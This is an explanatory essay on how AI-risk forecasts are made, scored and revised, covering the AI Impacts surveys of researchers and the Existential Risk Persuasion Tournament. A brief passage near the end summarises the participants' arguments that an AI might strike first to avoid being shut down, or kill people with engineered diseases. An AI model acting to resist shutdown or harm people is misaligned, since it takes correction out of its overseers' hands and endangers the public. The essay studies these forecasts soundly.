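# How forecasters of AI risk present worst cases and revise their expectations

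## Worst cases, probabilities and what it means to revise a forecast

Forecasts of AI risk are estimates of how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause great harm, when it might do so and by what route. The harms range from familiar kinds, such as a cyber attack on a power grid, to unprecedented ones, including human extinction. Forecasters can't calculate the chance of an unprecedented event from past cases, so they rely on judgment, models and extrapolated trends, and they revise their estimates as AI systems change.

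Forecasts of AI risk come from several sources. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who publish in machine learning. The Forecasting Research Institute runs tournaments and a standing panel whose members give probabilities and explain them. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, writes detailed stories of the near future and models when AI milestones will arrive. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast, and it combines the entries. Governments also commission scientific assessments, such as the International AI Safety Report. More than 30 nations and international organisations support its second edition, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

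The numbers come mostly from domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of the subject whether or not they have ever forecast anything, and from superforecasters, chosen for their forecasting record. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* recounts how IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded four large forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015, with questions on matters such as pandemics, changes of national leader and economic shifts. Philip Tetlock's team, one of five university teams, called its most accurate participants "superforecasters". They earned the name on short-run questions, and nobody knows how far their skill carries over to questions about the year 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of useful forecasts in this domain, because feedback on accuracy comes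 slowly and good short-run stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

### Scenarios, forecasts and planning assumptions

A scenario is a story of how events could go. Planners have defined the word so often that Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, assembled their definition from parts of existing ones instead of writing a new one. Scenario planning goes back to Herman Kahn at the RAND Corporation after the Second World War and Pierre Wack at Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s, who wanted managers to think through several futures before committing to one. It contributes to the study of AI risk by describing which event leads to which, who has to make decisions, and where a warning might come. A worst-case scenario describes a very bad outcome in this way, with or without a probability.

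Adding detail to a story makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a story has five steps and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of about 17%. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, accepts that this applies to his own work. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs in the story end up with. But other stories can reach the same ending, so the ending is at least as likely as any one story that leads to it. A critic who shows that one step is unlikely has therefore shown little about the ending without also considering the other ways of reaching it.

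A forecast is a probability attached to a claim. To be of much use, it needs a rule for settling whether the claim came true. The wording of the claim can matter as much as the number. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% probability of causing "catastrophic harm" within five years. The paper's examples of such harm are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and the financial threshold is far easier to reach. The Forecasting Research Institute uses "global catastrophe" only for the death of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period, which today would be over 800 million people. The same person could consistently forecast a 10% chance of "catastrophic harm" and a 1% chance of "global catastrophe".

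Expert elicitation is the practice of asking specialists for such probabilities using a set procedure. It provides estimates where there are no frequencies to count, but it cannot by itself show that those estimates are reliable.

A planning assumption is a case that people have decided to prepare for, and the clearest examples come from civil defence. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government defines a "reasonable worst-case scenario" as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. According to an official document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the case should be "challenging yet plausible" so that departments can compare risks and draw up contingency plans. The government warns on the register's website that these cases "are not a prediction of what is most likely to happen".

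The register's entry for "disease X", a pandemic from a pathogen nobody has yet identified, contains a story (a new disease spreads fast because people lack immunity), a planning assumption (half the population falls ill) and a forecast (a likelihood of between 5% and 25% over five years). Someone who reads the entry as "the government expects half the country to fall ill" has mistaken the planning assumption for a forecast, and so has someone who objects that this probably won't happen.

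The word "reasonable" also excludes the most extreme tail risks, which are outcomes that forecasters judge improbable but that would do very great harm. British planners leave these extremes out on purpose because no budget could cover them, but they include the outcomes that forecasters of extinction study. AI also fits the register awkwardly because the government classes it among "chronic" risks, which erode security or the economy over many years, and assesses those by a separate method from floods and power cuts. The government does require officials to show how AI would worsen the sudden emergencies on the main list.

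### The most likely year and the middle year

A forecast of when something will happen spreads probability over a range of years, which people commonly reduce to a single date in one of two ways. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project defines the modal year as the year in which a forecaster thinks a milestone is most likely to arrive, and the median arrival date as the date by which the forecaster gives it a 50% chance of having arrived.

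A forecaster might give a milestone a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 4% in each year from 2030 to 2039. Her mode is 2027, the most likely single year, though she thinks it 75% likely that the milestone will not arrive then. Her median is 2029, because the cumulative probability rises from 45% at the end of 2028 to 60% at the end of 2029. Both dates correctly summarize the same forecast. Forecasts of arrival dates often have this shape, because an event can come decades from now but cannot come before today, and the long right-hand tail pulls the median past the mode.

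Now let 2027 go by without the milestone. She crosses out that year and scales up the rest in proportion.

| Year | Chance before 2027 | Chance once 2027 has passed without the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 0% |
| 2028 | 20% | 26.7% |
| 2029 | 15% | 20% |
| 2030–2039 | 4% each year | 5.3% each year |

Her mode is now 2028 and her median 2030. Both are a year later than before, though she has learned only that the event did not happen this year. A journalist who compared the old mode with the new median would report a delay of three years, and the AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers compared its own forecasts in this way.

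A group's median forecast can be low even when a minority of its members are very worried. If three people put a risk at 1%, 2% and 60%, the median is 2% and the average is 21%.

### What a coherent forecaster can expect to learn

Many AI forecasts are conditional: they state a probability on the assumption that some other event happens. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* answered once for business as usual and once for a world with pragmatic safety measures, and in the second world five kinds of risk, among them weapons and cyberattacks, stayed above 10%. Conditional forecasts are also a check on unconditional ones, because the pieces have to add up. If E is the event and H the harm, then

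P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E).

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) describes finding an error in his own forecast. In an earlier report, he had put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI exists. Carlsmith asked himself whether he would really feel 92% sure of being fine if he were face to face with machines that outstripped people at science and strategy. He decided that he would not, and concluded that his 5% estimate had been too low.

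The same sum limits how a forecaster may revise a forecast. Suppose she puts a risk at 10% and sees a 20% chance of news next year that would raise her estimate to 30%. That possibility accounts for 0.2 × 30%, or 6 points, of today's figure. The remaining 4 points must come from the 80% chance that the news doesn't arrive, so in that case her estimate must fall to 5%. If she would instead stay at 10% without the news, her estimate today should be 14%.

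So a forecast should already equal the average of the values it might be revised to, weighted by their probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates a breach of this rule with the witch trials that Friedrich Spee saw as a confessor. If the accused fled, her accusers took that as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her. An accuser who knows that either result will make him more certain has no reason to wait for the result before becoming more certain.

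A good forecaster can sometimes guess the direction of her next update, as Carlsmith points out, though people often take the rule to forbid this. In the example above, she will probably move down, but she would gain nothing by doing so early, because an 80% chance of falling 5 points is balanced by a 20% chance of rising 20. The same pattern holds for any question with a deadline. The probability of "a major attack before 2030" falls slightly with each month that passes without one, and jumps to 100% if one happens. The likely update can also be upward. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that a coming AI model will be frighteningly capable, and who would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. Her figure today should be 42%. She will probably become more worried soon, but only by 8 points, and there is a 20% chance that her figure will fall by 32 points.

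A long run of revisions in one direction is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning, at least on a single question. The size of the revisions is better evidence. A forecast should have at most a 1-in-x chance of ever growing x-fold, because a greater chance would already have raised the current figure. Someone who goes from 0.01% to 0.1% has moved by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but at 0.01% she should have been at least 90% sure that her forecast would never rise that high. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) starts from the same property and derives a statistical test for forecasters who revise their beliefs too much.

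This applies to changes that come from evidence. Forecasters also change their published forecasts because they have fixed a model or redefined the milestone, and people call those changes updates too. If a date moves by two years because "AGI" now has a stricter definition, the change doesn't reflect new evidence about AI. The rule also doesn't require anyone to defend an old number. Carlsmith advises a person who said 0.1% last year and now believes 10% to simply say "oops".

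### Scoring a forecast once the outcome is known

Forecast evaluation contributes what elicitation and scenario writing cannot: a comparison with what happened. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau gave the field its standard tool. Forecasters in his day could raise their marks by "playing the system", that is, by announcing something other than what they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that takes away the incentive. In the form most people now use, the penalty for a forecast p is

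(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier added up the squares for "rain" and for "no rain", so his own scale runs from 0 to 2.) If the true chance is q, the expected penalty works out at (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster has no control over the second term, and she makes the first vanish by stating p = q. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. In the words of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, such rules encourage the forecaster "to make careful assessments and to be honest".

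The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, so a perfect score is 0 and all others are negative. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that a forecaster who gave zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and it recommends the log score for telling very low probabilities from extremely low ones. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that a forecaster's log scores over independent questions add up to the logarithm of the probability she gave to the full set of outcomes that occurred. The gap between two forecasters' totals therefore measures how strongly the outcomes support one over the other.

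The choice between the Brier score and the log score matters most for rare events. *Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes* (2017) gives the example of an event that has a 1-in-10 chance of happening each day. One forecaster says 0% every day and another says 25%. If the event happens on 10 days out of 100, the first collects a total Brier penalty of 10 and the second 11.25. (The paper prints 1 and 2.25, which leave out the 9 points that a forecaster who correctly said 10% every day would also lose.) The forecaster who called the event impossible gets the better Brier score because 0% is nearer to 10% than 25% is. Under the log score, that forecaster receives an infinite penalty the first time the event happens. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) finds the same difference between the scores for an event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000. The Brier score treats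 errors above and below the truth alike, and the paper considers it suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous. It is hard to see how that condition could hold for catastrophes.

### Why the scores barely reach the tail

Neither score helps much when two forecasters disagree about a catastrophe that has not happened. If one says 0.4% and the other says 3%, they disagree widely for most practical purposes, since the second thinks the catastrophe is more than seven times as likely.

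| | Forecast of 0.4% | Forecast of 3% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty, no event | 0.00002 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Brier penalty, event | 0.992 | 0.941 | 0.051 |
| Log score, no event | −0.004 | −0.030 | 0.026 |
| Log score, event | −5.52 | −3.51 | 2.01 |

If the catastrophe does not happen, the 0.4% forecast beats the 3% forecast by only 0.0009 Brier points, less than a forecaster could lose on one mediocre forecast of next month's oil price. The log score measures how much evidence the outcome provides. Each non-event adds 0.0265 to the lower forecast's lead, and odds of 20 to 1 in its favour require a lead of ln 20, or about 3.0, so reaching them takes about 113 independent non-events. The chance of 113 non-events in a row is 64% if the true risk is 0.4% each time and 3% if it is 3%. A single catastrophe would cancel 76 of those non-events.

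Earthquake forecasters can collect 113 trials by dividing a region into cells and waiting. A question about human extinction this century has only one trial, and nobody will be left to score the forecasts if the answer is yes. Asking about different AI disasters does not add independent trials, because the disasters share causes.

The same problem affects forecasts of quantities, such as the number of deaths in an epidemic or the year in which a milestone arrives. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) reviews proofs that proper scores cannot reliably distinguish between forecasts with different tails. For any such score, a forecast with the wrong tail can score almost as well, on average, as the true distribution. More ordinary data would not fix this, because the weakness is in the scores themselves.

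Researchers have therefore looked for nearer questions that bear on the distant one. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked experts on AI risk to build small networks of linked forecasting questions and looked for those whose answers would be most informative. Nearer questions can resolve in time to be scored, but their link to the distant one is again a matter of judgment, and forecasters differ about it. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025 than those who expected it later. The article warns that this connection is not automatic. A forecaster can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far off, because she thinks the benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Her short-run record could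 then be excellent without showing whether she is right about the long run.

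## Surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts

AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. It asks them when machines will be able to do everything that human workers do, and how good or bad the consequences will be. The questions have stayed nearly the same, so the surveys show how researchers' answers changed over eight years.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the first, from 2016. Researchers answered the newest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the survey's main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The answers were 21 months old on publication, so they don't show what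 researchers think now.

### How AI Impacts finds its respondents

AI Impacts takes a set of leading publication venues and invites every author whose contact details it can find, rather than choosing experts by reputation. In 2022 the venues were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Since 2023 it has added three more conferences and a journal, and it now sends about 20,000 invitations. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Respondents receive about $50.

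| Survey | Venues | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | above 15% |
| June–August 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% |

The newest survey's 10% response rate is based on 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

Most questions go to a random fraction of the respondents, and several have more than one wording. If two random groups give very different answers to two versions of a question, the wording is the likely cause.

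### How a median of 5% fits with a mean of 16%

Respondents answer two kinds of question about the worst outcomes. In the first, they assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the second, which has three versions, they estimate a single probability. The general version is about "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Another is about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI. The third, introduced in 2023, adds "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

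| Wording | Survey | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2022 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2023 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general | 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, through loss of control | 2023 | 10% | in a chart only | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 2023 | 5% | in a chart only | 41% |
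| Extinction or disempowerment, general | 2024 | 10% | 18.3% | pooled only |
| All three versions pooled | 2024 | 10% or more | 18.2% | 51% |

The main text of the 2025 paper plots the means for the three versions but doesn't give their values. The 16.2% comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey that asked a Harvard audience the same general question. For the newest survey, Portfolio and *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, both report a median of 10% and a mean of about 18%.

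The 5% figure became famous through the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls the headlines of the following January, all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure was the median of a very wide spread of answers to the general question, and the mean was 16.2%. The lower half of the answers were each 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean. The upper half must therefore have averaged at least 27%.

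The mean is the probability you would hold, on average, if you adopted the view of a randomly chosen respondent. A reader who knows only the median can't tell whether the more worried half of respondents said 10% or 50%.

The median can mislead about change, because people answer in round numbers. In 2023, 47% of respondents answered the general question with 10% or more. If another three or four in every hundred had said 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled. It did double in the newest survey, but the mean rose by only about two points. With the three versions of the question pooled for both years, the share answering 10% or more rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in the newest survey, a modest increase compared with the doubled median. The median can also hide a change, as it did between 2022 and 2023 on the "extremely bad" question. It stayed at 5%, while the mean fell from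 14% to 9% and the share at 10% or more fell by ten points.

The answers to the different wordings aren't very consistent. Extinction through loss of control can't be likelier than extinction from AI by any route, yet it received the higher median, though the gap in shares (51% against 47%) is small enough to be chance. The mismatch between the two kinds of question is larger. Most people would presumably count extinction or permanent disempowerment as "extremely bad", and the "extremely bad" question already assumes that human-level machines exist, so it should draw the higher probabilities. But its mean in 2023 was 9%, against 16.2% for the general question. The format probably explains part of this, because respondents who divide 100% among five outcomes can only raise the worst one by lowering another, whereas the general question covers a single outcome.

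It is also unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction. AI Impacts lists this among the survey's main weaknesses and thinks the fraction may be low, partly because some respondents wrote in about other catastrophes. Respondents also worry about some other harms more than extinction. In the newest survey, according to Portfolio, 83% thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while fewer than half said so of scenarios in which powerful AI has the wrong goals. Someone can consistently put extinction at 10% and still worry more, day to day, about deepfakes because she thinks they are almost certain.

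### The date for high-level machine intelligence

The surveys define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents forecast when this will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts the machines. They are also told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so their forecasts are conditional, and a delay caused by a war or a ban that stopped research would not prove them wrong.

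Each respondent supplies three points, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points, average the curves, and publish the year in which the average reaches 50%. This median can differ from the date that the middle respondent gave.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI (all tasks) | 50% chance of full automation (all occupations) | Gap in years |
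|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The forecast date for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away at the end of 2024. Nearly all of the change in that date came after 2022. (Portfolio gives 2059 as the date from the 2022 survey, while the journal paper gives 2060.)

Each survey reached a new set of authors, so the average forecast can move because researchers revise their views or because different researchers answer. Grace and colleagues found that respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America in all three of the earlier surveys. If graduates of Asian universities wrote a larger share of the papers one year, the average forecast would move earlier even if nobody had changed their mind. The Longitudinal Expert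 AI Panel, by contrast, questions the same people repeatedly.

The evidence suggests that the 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 reflects a real change of belief. The wording of the question stayed the same. AI Impacts widened the sample from two venues to six, but 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at the original two, and their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. The drop was also statistically significant among people who received the same form of the question. Forecasts for nearer milestones also moved earlier, but by only one year on average, with 21 of 32 tasks expected sooner and 11 later. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, which gave researchers an obvious reason to revise their forecasts.

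The further five-year drop in the newest survey is harder to interpret. AI Impacts used the same six venues, but the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. Its researchers also think the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at these venues, as Portfolio reports. If those people expect HLMI sooner than academics do, having too few of them in the sample would hide part of a shift towards earlier dates. The drop is small enough that changes in who answered could explain much of it.

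Of the 18 tasks in the first survey, in 2016, 15 had later forecast dates by 2022 and 2023. Some of this shift could occur without any change in outlook, because a median date moves later when years pass without the event. The HLMI date has steadily moved closer despite this effect, which makes the change more striking than it looks.

### Two rewordings that move the date by decades

Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years. A person with settled beliefs would describe the same probability curve either way.

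The 2023 survey randomly assigned respondents to name either years or probabilities for HLMI. Those who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in about 2040, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057. On average, only the first group thought HLMI more likely than not by 2043, twenty years after the survey. The 2016 and 2022 surveys show a difference in the same direction.

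The 17-year gap between the answers to the two question forms is larger than the drop from 2060 to 2047 that made the news. The trend toward earlier dates still holds, because AI Impacts uses both forms in every survey and combines the answers, so a constant distortion largely cancels when surveys are compared. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, at 34 years away, was nearer than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. The combined date of 2047 is less reliable than the trend because it depends on the decision to give each form to half the sample.

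Asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the forecast date even further. The surveys ask some respondents about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. Yet the average forecast for occupations was 69 years later than the one for tasks in 2023, and is still 56 years later in the newest survey.

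Grace and colleagues say they do not know why respondents gave a later date for the automation of all occupations than for HLMI, but they point to two differences between the questions that might matter. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed. And before the question about all occupations, respondents forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated, then name a job they expect to be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought hard about a job that is especially difficult to automate may well give a later date than someone who has thought about "every task" in the abstract. If so, the later date might be the more considered one. Citing only 2042 leaves out the later answer that the same field gave to nearly the same question.

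### Objections and replies

Most of the people AI Impacts writes to don't answer, and critics suspect that those who do are unusually worried about AI. AI Impacts replies that its vague invitation gives worried people little extra reason to respond, and that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. It also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, so that figure can't be explained by people who want to warn the world about AI.

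That is a good answer to the charge that activists have captured the survey, but it doesn't rule out a milder bias. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5%. Because only 15% of those invited responded, the median for everyone invited would stay at 5% or more only if about 49% of the people who didn't answer would also have given at least 5%. If that share were ten points lower than among respondents, the median would fall below 5%. The known differences in who responded would bias the results in opposite directions. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia also responded less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that such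 surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. AI Impacts accepts that it could do more, for instance by paying some people far more than $50 and checking whether the extra respondents answer differently.

Another objection is that building AI systems doesn't make anyone good at forecasting them. Grace and colleagues largely concede this, citing research in which subject specialists forecast poorly and noting that answers so far apart can't all be close to the truth. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters also gave much lower estimates of the risk than experts did. The case for listening to researchers anyway is that averages of many noisy guesses are sometimes accurate, and that governments have to act on somebody's guess. Grace adds that people used to claim nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and that the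 surveys refute this even if every estimate in them is inaccurate.

The most damaging objection is that the surveys' own results change when questions are reworded. If an apparently trivial change moves a date by 17 years, neither version can precisely measure what the field believes. The way a question is asked could affect estimates of small probabilities far more. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), college graduates who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X" gave AI extinction risks almost six orders of magnitude lower than others did.

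AI Impacts doubts that its respondents are merely bad at expressing tiny numbers. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why she would write 5. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more practice with such probabilities, gave similar or somewhat higher answers. These are reasonable points, but nobody has run the lightning experiment on AI researchers, and all of the extinction questions ask for percentages, so the agreement among their answers can't show what a different scale would produce. In Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, Grace calls the general belief in a risk that isn't minuscule "much more telling than the exact percentage risk".

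## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which put superforecasters and domain experts into teams to argue about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. This demanded more of participants than the AI Impacts surveys, whose respondents never have to defend their numbers. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether the best short-run forecasters held any particular view of the long run.

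The institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the tournament's 169 participants. But Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, lists 88 superforecasters as answering the questions on AI. That is more than 80, so the institute probably swapped the two counts. Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI, and the expert figures for AI risk are the medians of their forecasts.

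### Four rounds of forecasting

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the institute merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second debate and another revision. Finally, it showed the merged groups what the other groups had forecast and argued, and everyone could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

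The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for written explanations that helped other people forecast better. Someone who knew a good argument therefore had a financial reason to share it.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes a passage from the full study in which about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated human extinction as a priority. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People who stayed for the full four months without hourly pay may differ from colleagues who declined or dropped out, and nobody has measured by how much.

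### How to pay for a forecast about 2100

The institute can award accuracy prizes for questions that resolve in 2024 or 2030 because it can wait for the answers. For later dates, it used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts, then predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast, and closer predictions earned higher scores. Suppose a participant thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, but expects the median forecast to be 2% among superforecasters and 8% among experts. She enters all three numbers, but only the 2% and the 8% affect her score.

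The argument for reciprocal scoring is that anyone trying to predict what careful people will conclude has to think through the same evidence they do. According to Hadshar, people who predict others' forecasts well also tend to be accurate on short-range questions, though it is unclear whether this extends to long-range ones. But the incentive is indirect. It cannot reward a participant for being right about 2100 when everyone else is wrong, and once she has a good idea of everyone else's forecasts, it gives her no direct reason to think hard about her own.

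People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% among all AI experts, but that top fifth had five people.

Reciprocal scores may reflect something other than insight into the future, so this is not necessarily a reason to trust the lower figures. The two groups predicted the experts' views about equally well. Superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other. People may also assume that others think as they do. If so, a participant whose own forecast is near the median will score well without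 special insight, while a very worried one will score badly. There is some sign of this in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, where Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it.

### The forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

The table gives each group's median after the last round. Catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction includes any fall in world population below 5,000.

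| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% | 2 |
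| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The two groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. The superforecasters' medians for 2100 imply about an 18% chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, and the experts' medians imply a 25% chance.

The experts and superforecasters differed most, proportionally, about the near future. The experts thought extinction from AI by 2030 was 200 times as likely as the superforecasters did. Waiting until 2030 is unlikely to settle the disagreement, because both groups gave extinction such a low probability that their forecasts will score almost the same if it doesn't happen.

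Superforecasters ranked AI and nuclear weapons differently for catastrophe and extinction. They considered a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but they considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). A headline calling either one "the greatest threat" would therefore be correct for only one of these outcomes.

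The experts were also more pessimistic than the superforecasters about risks other than AI. Clancy reports that the experts put the chance of a genetically engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100 at 10.25%, while the superforecasters put it at 4%. For natural pathogens, the figures were about 8% and 3.6%. Across all participants, those who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Part of the disagreement about AI therefore seems to come from different general views of how fragile the world is, which a debate about AI alone would be unlikely to change.

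Whether a policy looks worthwhile can depend on whether one believes the experts or the superforecasters. Clancy used the tournament's pandemic forecasts to ask whether speeding up science does more good than harm, given that advances in biology may also make terrorists more dangerous. He estimates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, the experts' figures make faster science a bad bet for anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, it is a bad bet only for someone who values the future vastly more than that. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but he can't show that they are right.

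The two groups disagreed less about spending than about probabilities. The institute asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put AI second, behind nuclear weapons, only when asked after the tournament how they would allocate $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on these risks. The superforecasters may therefore have regarded AI as a smaller but neglected risk.

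### Why months of debate changed so few minds

The institute reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite payments for persuading others. When the tournament ended, the experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

The teams exchanged substantive arguments, many of them about whether an AI could physically kill everyone. Doubters pointed to the logistics and said an AI would gain little by hunting down the millions of people in remote places. Others replied that there were many possible weapons, including engineered diseases, and that an AI might need to succeed only once. The teams also argued over motive. An AI might attack first to prevent people from shutting it down, or it might use up resources that people need to live, without any ill will.

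Karger and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper that participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. Someone who forecasts next year's inflation risks embarrassment if she is wrong, but the risk is smaller for forecasts about the more distant future. If fear of embarrassment keeps people honest, they should let their convictions sway their forecasts most on distant questions. Strong believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, as Karger and colleagues predict.

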